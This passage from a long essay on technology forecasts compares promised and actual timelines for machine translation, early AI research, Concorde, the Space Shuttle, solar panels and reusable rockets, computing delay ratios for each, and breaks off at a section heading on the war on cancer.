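Nuclear power never delivered its most famous promise, the benefit to households that Strauss described, but it has avoided a large amount of carbon dioxide emissions, a benefit he didn't mention. The World Nuclear Association estimates that it has avoided 97 billion tonnes since 1970 if coal would otherwise have supplied the electricity, or 44 billion if gas would have. As an industry body, the association has every reason to choose generous assumptions, but even the lower figure is a large benefit.

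## Artificial intelligence, 1954 to 1974

Research on artificial intelligence began in the 1950s, soon after the first computers went on sale. The field's founders wanted machines to do things that seemed to require human intelligence, such as translating languages, playing chess and proving theorems. Several predicted that machines would rival people within about a generation. Unlike the nuclear forecasters, who had known how to build a reactor but misjudged its cost and the demand for it, the AI researchers were promising machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

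### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences, and a computer printed them in English. One translation read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) reported the event on the front page of the *New York Times*. IBM had supplied the computer, and linguists at Georgetown University had worked out the translation method.

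The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings. Hutchins explains one of the rules in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Russian puts the two halves of the rank "major general" in the opposite order, so the machine's dictionary gave the Russian for "general" the code 21 and the Russian for "major" the code 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. The linguists had chosen the sentences themselves, so they knew which problems the rules would have to solve.

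Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only 17 times its rules. Few reporters mentioned a statement in IBM's press release that translating even a small part of two languages took two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

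The US government paid for a decade of research on machine translation. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the results. ALPAC concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no machine could translate general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely to do so soon. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than human translation. In tests on physics papers, readers of uncorrected machine translations were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

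ALPAC printed passages from a Russian article on space biology as four systems had recently translated them. In one, the guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". ALPAC pointed out that the 1954 sentences were easier to read than these, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because the 1954 system only had to handle sentences its builders had picked, whereas the later ones had to handle any text they were given. He is right that the comparison was unfair to the later systems. The difference in input also explains why the 1954 forecast was so far off, since Dostert was extrapolating from hand-picked sentences, which were easier to translate.

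Faster translation would not have helped much anyway, because translation wasn't the main cause of delay. The US Air Force's machine translation service took 109 days on average to deliver a document, mostly because of editing, production and queues. Its outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, or 78 days for a document of 10,000 words. There was no shortage of translators either. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

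The report ended most American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. ALPAC put past spending at $20 million, although Hutchins estimates that only $12 to $13 million went to American research on the subject. He also notes that several projects had stopped before the report appeared, and that one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose". But ALPAC had not recommended abandoning the science, and its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the study of language by computer.

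On the most generous reading, Dostert's forecast was fulfilled by 1963, when the Georgetown system was in regular use at two laboratories. That gives a delay ratio of 1.8, but the system translated only from Russian, and badly. The latest reasonable date is 2013, by which time computers could translate most passages well enough to understand. That gives a ratio of 11.8.

### The Dartmouth summer

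The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer project at Dartmouth College. They asked for ten people and two months to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems if a carefully selected group worked on it for a summer.

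*AI prediction case study 1* describes this as a plausible plan by the best-qualified people available. They had built computers and programming tools, and they were used to solving hard problems by making a simple model and then improving it. Understanding an English sentence proved much harder for computers than mathematics, but there was little reason to suspect this at the time, because computers could already do mathematics that few people could manage. Researchers later gave the name Moravec's paradox to this pattern, in which computers often have difficulty with tasks that people find easy, such as seeing and moving, but can easily do some that people find hard.

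An advance on a single problem would have fulfilled the proposal, which promised less than its critics remember. By 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program that found proofs in logic, which arguably counts as such an advance. The proposal's two-month deadline is too short for a delay ratio to mean much. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

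### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell made the best-known predictions with a deadline in a 1957 lecture. They said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts from the lecture.

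They based these predictions on programs that already existed. Besides their own theorem prover, these included a program that played decent checkers, several that played basic chess, one that designed small electric motors, and one that composed music on a computer in Illinois. But Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". Not everyone was as confident. An article in Fortune (1958) predicted that a computer would "someday" prove a new theorem.

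IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after 40 years instead of the predicted 10, a delay ratio of 4.0. The date for music depends on how good the music had to be. Beeson reports in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that even professors of music could not tell pieces by David Cope's programs from Mozart or Bach, and that other programs had met Simon's lower standard much earlier. The ratio for music is therefore at most 4.0. The prediction about psychology failed. Many psychologists came to think of the mind as a kind of computer, but most of their theories are still verbal or statistical, so the ratio is at least 6.9.

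In a 1998 email, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He had a point about the direction of progress, since many people in 1957 would have denied that a computer could ever do these things. But the date he gave was thirty years too early.

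### What counts as an important theorem?

When Simon and Newell's prediction about a theorem came true depends on how much of the work the computer had to do. In 1966, within their deadline, a person guiding a program called SAM towards a known theorem noticed that one of its equations answered an open question. The program contributed to a new result, but only the person recognised it.

In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove the famous four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. But people had already reduced the problem to 1,476 cases and the computer only checked them, so Beeson doesn't count the proof.

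He does count the Robbins conjecture, which a program called EQP proved in 1996. The conjecture says that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski had studied it without finding a proof. EQP ran for eight days and produced a fifteen-line proof that people could easily check.

In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton agrees that the Robbins result was important but argues that EQP didn't discover it, because a person had proposed the conjecture. By that standard, he found no important theorem that a computer had both discovered and proved by 2002.

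In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. The result is far more important than the Robbins conjecture, but the computer worked less independently. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Nobody can read the proof in the ordinary way. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*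 (Romero, 2026).

Colton's standard would also exclude a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since Riemann proposed it. But the standard seems too strict, because it would mean that Andrew Wiles made no discovery when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Simon described his own program as able to "discover proofs", so he probably meant finding a proof, not coming up with the theorem. That makes 1996 the fairest date, with a delay ratio of 3.9. Counting the 1966 result instead would give 0.9, and waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give 6.9.

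### Machines smarter than people

The British mathematician I. J. Good went further than Simon. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989. People could then have the machine design a better one, and an "explosion" of progress would follow. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced how Good's dates changed. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that, before the end of the century, someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years.

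Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, and that researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 30 years, his deadline was 1997. Whether machines have met his description since then depends on how many exceptions "few" allows. His ratio is 2.0 if the systems of 2026 meet it, and higher if they don't. Good's definition is harder to meet because it covers every intellectual activity.

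| Prediction | Deadline | Fulfilled | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: useful machine translation | 1959 | 1963 to 2013 | 1.8 to 11.8 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important theorem | 1967 | 1996 | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music of aesthetic value | 1967 | By about 1997 | At most 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: psychology as programs | 1967 | Not yet | At least 6.9 |
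| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | Not yet | At least 4.0 |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Not yet | At least 1.7 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | About 1997 | Disputed | At least 2.0 |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 2004 | Not yet | At least 1.6 |

Good's later forecasts score better than his 1962 one mainly because they allowed more time.

### Two famous quotations

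Histories of AI often quote Simon's prediction from 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to say where people would keep an advantage, such as in handling rough surroundings and providing face-to-face services. Simon was describing how people and machines would divide the work, and he expected people to still have some of it to do.

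This is only a partial defense of the prediction. Simon distinguished what machines would be technically able to do from what it would pay to have them do, and his twenty-year prediction was about the former. In terms of the four tests, he promised that machines would work, but not that they would be cheap enough to replace everyone. In 1980 machines could not do all the work a person could, and they still can't, so the ratio is at least 3.3.

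The other quotation should probably be dropped. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the Stanford robot the article was about. He also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

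Minsky later said he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of either man giving such an estimate before 1977, so this may be how Minsky preferred to remember it. Minsky's own written prediction from 1967 is better evidence of what he believed at the time.

### What other researchers expected

In 1972 Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher in Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later than that. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 respondents and notes that their median estimate of fifty years was longer than the median in almost all later surveys. It adds that public statements tend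 to be more optimistic than what researchers in general expect.

The survey doesn't prove this was true in the 1950s and 1960s, because Michie carried it out five years after Minsky's prediction and six years after the ALPAC report. Some respondents may have been optimists who had changed their minds. But there were doubters earlier too. Most early papers on AI contained no forecast of how fast the field would progress, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to include one.

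Shannon was one of the doubters, although he had signed the Dartmouth proposal. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which many parts do the job together and no single part has an easily described function, and that designing it might be very difficult. At the same event McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade Pierce, who would later chair ALPAC, that machines would soon do much more. When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer might eventually learn to read, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

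Someone asking about AI in 1961 would have heard "within our lifetime" from the most famous optimists, but would have been much less certain after asking Shannon or Pierce. Muehlhauser thinks he might have been persuaded by the optimists after a few hours of reading, but probably not after forty hours.

### Why small successes were misleading

Many early programs solved problems by search. They tried each possible step, then each step that could follow it, and so on until they reached a solution. If there are $b$ choices at each step and the solution is $d$ steps away, the number of sequences to examine is

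$$N = b^d$$

Trying every possible sequence of steps works well on small problems. With 3 choices at each of 4 steps, there are only 81 sequences, but with 10 choices at each of 20 steps, there are 100 billion billion. Researchers call this rapid growth combinatorial explosion.

Chess shows how little faster computers help. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves each turn and a computer can examine a million positions a second, far more than any 1950s machine could.

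| Turns ahead, counting both players | Final positions to examine | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

A computer 900 times as fast can look only two turns further in the same time, one for each player. To play perfectly by trying every possible move, it would have to examine about $10^{120}$ games, more than the number of atoms in the known universe, as Dr. Dobb's notes. A program can skip moves that cannot affect its choice. At best this roughly doubles how far ahead it can look, but the number of positions still grows exponentially.

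The founders of AI knew about this problem. The Dartmouth proposal discusses how inefficient it is to try every possibility. Simon and Newell hoped to avoid this with heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which steps to try. A chess program that considers only the 3 most promising moves out of 30 examines just 729 positions to look six turns ahead, a million times fewer than if it considered all 30. But if the best move isn't among those three, the program will never find it. Good heuristics therefore require a lot of knowledge about the subject, although a few simple ones are enough for a small problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon's own chess program took more than an hour per move.

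Translation has the same difficulty. If each word in a 20-word sentence could mean three things, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of meanings. People rule out nearly all of them without noticing. One of the systems that ALPAC examined translated a list of plants as wheat, peas, "onion/bow", pine, beans, radish and carrot, because the Russian word *luk* can mean an onion or a bow. A human reader would know that *luk* meant an onion in a list of plants, but the program lacked this common-sense knowledge, so it printed both words. Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1964 that the field had met a "semantic barrier" and that machines would translate well only when they could understand the text.

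Chess also turned out to be a poor guide to intelligence in general. Shannon had recommended it in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* as a good place to start because its moves and goal are clearly defined. Many researchers believed that whatever made a program good at chess would carry over to other kinds of thinking. But most real problems lack the clear definition that made chess convenient for a computer.

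### Dreyfus's objections

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed early case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He said AI kept repeating a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He thought the difficulties came from a mistaken picture of how people think. Human chess players don't examine thousands of positions, and people use context to understand an ambiguous sentence, usually without noticing. He doubted that programmers could turn these abilities into explicit rules.

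*AI prediction case study 2* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2013) calls these criticisms astonishingly prescient for 1965, and largely right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but changed his mind after reading Dreyfus's paper. He found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it at the time, and had often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus's mocking tone probably made its reception worse.

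Dreyfus went wrong when he turned these difficulties into a limit. He suggested that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. He wrote that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital machines. But Deep Blue was digital, and so are today's AI systems. Muehlhauser partly defends him, arguing that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. That reading makes his argument much stronger, because modern systems get most of their abilities by learning from examples rather than from rules that people wrote. But Dreyfus didn't foresee that digital computers could learn this way.

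One reader of the case study questioned how much credit Dreyfus deserves, comparing him to a stopped clock because someone who always predicts failure will be right whenever progress is slow. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also explained what would go wrong. This seems right for 1965, but it would have been hard to recognise at the time because Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting nearly all the best-known experts, and most outsiders who do that are mistaken.

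### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research. He saw value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much less impressed by work meant to connect the two, mainly on robots and general problem-solving programs. He blamed its poor results largely on combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger.

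The council published several replies alongside his report. In one, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the work Lighthill had dismissed was basic research with its own aims. McCarthy later made a similar argument in a review, saying that researchers could study how problem-solving works without building a useful product or explaining the brain. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that the subject had no purpose, but it doesn't show that the research was succeeding. Lighthill had identified a real obstacle, though he hadn't shown that it was permanent.

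The British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. American funding also became harder to get, partly because Congress now required military research to serve a specific military purpose. Some histories therefore date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low expectations, from about 1973. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson instead describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up. By then, most researchers had stopped promising human-level machines soon. Many turned to expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. In the 1980s, the British government restored the funding it had cut.

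## Concorde, the Space Shuttle and solar panels

Unlike the early AI researchers, the engineers behind Concorde and the Space Shuttle built the machines they had promised, and both flew for decades. But airlines flew fewer than a tenth of the Concordes that the British government had counted on, and the Shuttle flew about a tenth as often as NASA, the US space agency, had promised. Solar panels, by contrast, became several hundred times cheaper over half a century, and official forecasters kept underestimating how fast they would spread.

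### Concorde

Concorde was an airliner that crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. Britain and France agreed to develop it in November 1962. That month Julian Amery, the British aviation minister, told the Cabinet that the makers could sell at least 150 to 170 aircraft. Officials estimated that development would cost £150 to £170 million.

Ministers had reasons to doubt these figures. Owen's *Concorde* (2002) recounts that the committee that examined the project admitted it had reached no final conclusion. Henry Brooke of the Treasury worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, Britain's state airline, would put their own money into it. Part of the motive for the project was diplomatic, since Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community and wanted closer ties with the continent, according to the CIA's *The Supersonic Transport Race* (1967).

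Most later forecasts were higher still. Lockheed, an American manufacturer, expected a market for about 300 Concordes, a figure that an MP put to the government in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1966). Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015) gives the British and French industry's projection of 350. According to a letter published by FlightGlobal, the largest forecast came from Sir George Edwards, the head of Concorde's British maker, and included later versions of the aircraft.

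| Forecast | Concordes | Forecast divided by the 14 that entered service |
|---|---|---|
| British government, 1962 | At least 150 to 170 | 11 to 12 |
| Lockheed, 1966 | About 300 | 21 |
| Concorde's British sales manager, 1967 | Possibly 400 by 1980 | 29 |
| British and French industry, 1967 | 350 by 1980 | 25 |
| *The Observer*, 1968 | At most 100 | 7 |
| Sir George Edwards, 1971 | 1,500 by 2000 | 107 |

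By March 1967, sixteen airlines had taken options on 72 Concordes, which didn't oblige them to buy. The CIA called the sales manager's figures overly optimistic and noted that the makers would have to sell more than 130 just to pay for the factory tooling. Only the British and French state airlines eventually bought any.

Concorde's sales forecasts were too high even after allowing for a ban on supersonic flight over land. People often blame the poor sales on the sonic boom, the shock wave that a supersonic aircraft drags along the ground. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed many of the routes the makers had hoped for. The sales manager said his forecast of 400 already allowed for such a ban, a 25 percent surcharge on tickets and a strong American competitor. The industry officials who projected 350 sales thought a ban might cut that number by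 up to 40 percent, which would still have left at least 210. The American competitor never arrived, because Congress stopped paying for it in 1971.

Fuel and range explain much of the remaining gap. Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 carrying roughly four times as many passengers, and the price of oil quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Concorde's planned range of 3,500 nautical miles was enough for Paris to New York but not for a non-stop flight across the Pacific. Noise near airports made the plane unwelcome in some cities it could reach.

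Selling more aircraft might not have rescued the project. By February 1967 the estimated cost of development had tripled to £450 million, plus £50 million for contingencies, according to Hansard (1967). A year later, in Hansard (1968), an MP quoted *The Observer*'s calculation that, with 100 sales, each aircraft would cost £8 million to build and carry £7 million of the development cost, but sell for £7 million. On those figures the makers would lose £1 million on every Concorde before paying back any of the development cost. By 1969 the government hoped to recover only about a third of that cost, an estimate a minister repeated in Hansard (1969).

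Concorde was late, but not extremely late. The Engineer's *This week in 1962* reproduces the original timetable, which had it ready for service in 1970. Passengers first flew on it in January 1976, after 13 years instead of 8, a delay ratio of 1.6. It then flew for 27 years and halved the journey time for those who could afford it. It worked, but failed the tests of cost and use. The forecasts were mostly sales claims for a project that governments wanted for political reasons. The Treasury and the CIA, which had nothing to sell, were both more accurate.

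### The Space Shuttle

President Nixon approved the Shuttle on 5 January 1972. In its press package for the announcement, *Planned Development of the Space Shuttle Vehicle* (1972), NASA promised that a flight would cost less than $10 million and that the price of putting a pound of cargo into orbit would fall from $600 or $700 to $100. The savings would come from reusing most of the vehicle up to 100 times, whereas earlier rockets flew once. NASA added that the total savings would depend on how often the Shuttle flew.

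This was modest by the standards of the time. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, Max Hunter of Lockheed had proposed in 1970 that 95 flights a year would bring the cost down to about $350,000 per flight.

NASA had also commissioned an economic study. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, calculated that the Shuttle would pay for itself at 25 to 30 flights a year. They assumed 514 to 624 flights between 1979 and 1990, or 43 to 52 a year. This assumption must have looked cautious, since by their count American launches in the late 1960s had been equivalent to about 60 Shuttle flights a year. But the United States was competing intensely with the Soviet Union in those years, so they were a poor guide to what Congress would pay for after the Moon landing.

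The GAO, which audits for Congress, doubted NASA's estimates of how much money the Shuttle would save. Its *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) reports that NASA first claimed the Shuttle would save $5.2 billion over existing rockets, based on 581 flights. While the GAO was checking this, NASA raised the number of flights to 779 and the saving to $16 billion. Using the original plan and a 10 percent interest rate, the GAO found that by 1990 the Shuttle would cost slightly more than a new family of throwaway rockets. It also questioned nine of NASA's assumptions, including that launching the Shuttle would take fewer people than launching a smaller uncrewed rocket. The GAO advised Congress to base its decision on grounds other than economics.

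Engineers came fairly close to their own targets. NASA promised that the Shuttle would first reach orbit in 1978, and it did so in April 1981, a delay ratio of 1.3. But the fleet made only 135 flights in 30 years, an average of 4.5 a year, and never more than nine in any year. NASA had assumed that it would lose at most one orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, in the first 1,000 flights. It lost two in those 135 flights, and fourteen people died.

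*Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) puts total spending on the shuttle through 2010 at 192 billion dollars in 2010 prices, or about 1.5 billion per flight. Without the development years, the figure is about 1.2 billion. NASA had promised 10 million dollars per flight, about 42 million in 2010 prices, so the average flight cost at least 28 times what was promised. Even with a full load of 65,000 pounds, 1.2 billion dollars per flight is about 18,500 dollars a pound. That is six or seven times the inflation-adjusted cost NASA gave for the old rockets, though most of those carried no people.

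The main reason is that most of the Shuttle's costs were fixed. If $F$ is the yearly cost of being able to fly at all, $m$ is the extra cost of one more flight, and $n$ is the number of flights in a year, then

$$\text{average cost per flight} = \frac{F}{n} + m$$

GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) supplies the numbers. The average flight cost 413.5 million dollars that year, but NASA estimated that cancelling one would save only 44.4 million. The other 369.1 million was that flight's share of the staff and facilities that NASA had to keep in any case. At eight flights a year, those fixed costs come to about 2.95 billion dollars, and changing only the number of flights gives these averages:

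| Flights a year | Average cost per flight (millions of 1993 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 783 |
| 8 | 414 |
| 24 | 167 |
| 48 | 106 |

In an interview for Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), Pielke says that NASA had talked of 48 flights a year. At that rate, each flight would have cost a quarter as much as it did at eight flights a year. That would still have been 3.5 times the promised price of about $30 million in 1993 dollars, even assuming NASA could have flown six times as often without hiring anyone or building another orbiter. The cost of adding one flight was closer to the promise, at about 1.5 times the promised price.

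Those fixed costs were largely for staff. The Shuttle needed 35,000 people to maintain it, according to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011). Technicians had to inspect and repair its engines and heat-resistant tiles between flights. After each fatal accident, NASA stopped flying for more than two years while most of the costs continued. High prices also gave satellite owners a reason to use other rockets, which left fewer flights to spread the fixed costs over.

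Pielke and his colleague Radford Byerly showed how much a forecast improves when it is based on past data. In 1992 they used eight years of Shuttle data to predict that flights from 1991 to 2010 would cost an average of about $800 million each. The actual average was about $1 billion. They were partly lucky, because two of their errors partly offset each other. NASA flew 4.7 times a year instead of the eight they expected, but it also spent less each year than they expected.

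### Solar panels

In the mid-1970s a solar panel cost more than 100 dollars per watt of capacity, in today's money. By 2025 the price was between 10 and 30 cents, depending on the country, although some Chinese manufacturers were selling at a loss. Total production had doubled about 23 times in between. Solar's learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls with each doubling, is usually estimated at about 20 percent. That would have brought the price down only to about 60 cents, so the rate over the whole period was higher, at 22 to 26 percent.

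The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose scenarios many governments use for planning, missed most of this. Its *World Energy Outlook* for 2009 projected 244 GW of solar capacity worldwide by 2030. The world passed that in 2016, after 7 years instead of 21, a delay ratio of 0.33. In 2025 alone, people installed 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). China installed 368 GW of that, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). Solar panels generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours that year, slightly more than all the world's nuclear reactors.

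*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a study described by pv magazine, examined every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. The projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but those for renewable electricity, especially solar, were much too low. The International Energy Agency's scenarios show what would happen under particular policies and are not forecasts, and governments did keep adding new subsidies. But a scenario that is wrong in the same direction for decades is a poor planning tool, and subsidies alone don't explain why panels became so cheap.

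The agency's short-term forecasts are now much better. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the agency expected additions of nearly 600 GW that year. Its longer-term scenarios still show growth slowing sharply. Under existing policies, solar additions would average 540 GW a year through 2035, less than in 2025, which pv magazine attributes largely to the difficulty of fitting so much solar power into electricity grids. In a second scenario they would average 650 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency could be right this time because the grid problems are real, but its record is a reason to expect more solar than it forecasts.

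Solar power did better than forecasters expected, but not as well as some of its promoters promised. In 1975 a US government research project set out to get panels down to 50 cents a watt by 1986. Allowing for inflation, prices reached that level around 2010, so it took about 35 years instead of 11, a delay ratio of about 3. Someone judging solar power in 1990 would have grouped it with Concorde as a technology that had fallen short of its promises.

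### Why some technologies get cheaper

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt proposed an explanation in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020). They sorted energy technologies by how complex their design is and how much builders have to adapt each one to its site, its users and local rules. Simple, standardised technologies, such as solar panels, tend to have high learning rates. Nuclear plants are complex and need a lot of adaptation, and their costs can rise with experience, as happened with the American reactors. This is more a classification than a statistical test, and several of the differences occur together, so it can't show how much each one matters.

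Flyvbjerg's data show a similar pattern. His database covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. *How Big Things Get Done* reports that nuclear power stations ran 120 percent over budget on average and aerospace projects 60 percent, compared with 13 percent for wind farms and 1 percent for solar farms. Unlike a learning rate, an overrun measures how well people estimated a cost, not whether the cost fell. Solar probably does better on both measures because builders repeat the same small job many times.

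The learning curve shows how much repetition matters. Suppose that Concorde had had the same 20 percent learning rate as solar panels. The makers built 14 for airlines, which is fewer than four doublings, so the last would still have cost 43 percent as much as the first. At about 500 watts each, the panels installed in 2025 alone numbered more than a billion, or thirty doublings from a single panel. (An AI model answers billions of requests, and the price of using one has also fallen quickly.)

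The size of a technology affects how quickly people can learn from each attempt, as well as how often they can try. A solar panel manufacturer can test a new process on a small batch and throw the batch away if it fails, and a faulty panel doesn't endanger passengers as a faulty aircraft can. A reactor builder may wait ten years to see whether a change worked, and safety rules make changes expensive.

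Solar power itself provides a good check, because only part of a solar system is made in a factory. A rooftop system in the United States still costs roughly 3 dollars per watt, and the panels account for only about a tenth of that. The rest goes to things such as wiring, permits, labour and finding customers, and installers have to repeat much of this work for every roof. Those costs have fallen far more slowly than panel prices.

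Concorde is harder to explain this way, because workers assembled it in factories to a standard design, as they did the Boeing airliners that sold in their hundreds. But its early price was too high for nearly every airline, so production stopped before experience could lower it. Solar panels were also expensive at first, but they had buyers who needed them for satellites and remote equipment, and later government subsidies in countries such as Germany supported sales.

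### Reusable rockets

The American company SpaceX has made it routine to reuse a rocket's first stage, even though rockets are large, complex and dangerous, like reactors and the Shuttle. In December 2015 it landed the first stage of its Falcon 9 after a launch to orbit, and in 2017 it began reflying used first stages. Some have since flown more than 30 times. In 2024 the Falcon 9 flew about as many times as the Shuttle had in thirty years.

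Its list price is about 70 million dollars. With reuse it can lift about 17.5 tonnes, so a full load costs roughly 1,800 dollars a pound, three times what NASA promised in 1972, after adjusting for inflation. SpaceX's own costs are lower. A company executive said in 2020 that a launch with a used first stage cost 28 million dollars, or about 145 dollars a pound in 1972 money. That is close to the 100 dollars NASA had promised by the end of the 1970s, but still above it and 40 years late, a delay ratio of at least 6. Customers have received only part of the saving, since the list price was already about 62 million dollars in 2016.

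The Falcon 9 looks less like an exception when judged by repetition rather than size. Each rocket has ten engines of nearly the same design, and SpaceX throws away the upper stage after every flight, so its factory has to make more than a hundred upper stages a year. Most flights carry no crew, so SpaceX could practise landings with rockets that had already delivered their cargo, and it crashed several before one succeeded. The Shuttle carried astronauts from its first flight, so NASA could not risk learning that way.

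SpaceX also solved the problem of fixed costs by becoming its own largest customer. About two thirds of its launches in 2024 carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service. NASA had needed outside customers for 48 Shuttle flights a year, but there wasn't enough demand.

This account is easier to give in hindsight. In 2015, a forecaster who used reusable spacecraft as the reference class would have had little evidence besides the Shuttle, and would have expected another failure. Looking at the planned number of flights would have given a better answer, but only if the forecaster believed the company's own forecast of demand, and that kind of forecast had misled people about the Shuttle.

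## The war on cancer, 1971 to 2026

In the late 1960s, American campaigners thought scientists understood cancer almost as well as engineers had understood the physics of flight before starting on Concorde and the Space Shuttle. They believed that curing it was now mainly a matter of money and organisation. Over the next half century, campaigners, charities, politicians and the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, repeatedly set deadlines for defeating the disease or sharply reducing deaths. They have missed every checkable deadline that has passed. Even so, an American is now about a third less likely to die of cancer than an American of the same age was in 1991.

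### What campaigners promised and what the law said

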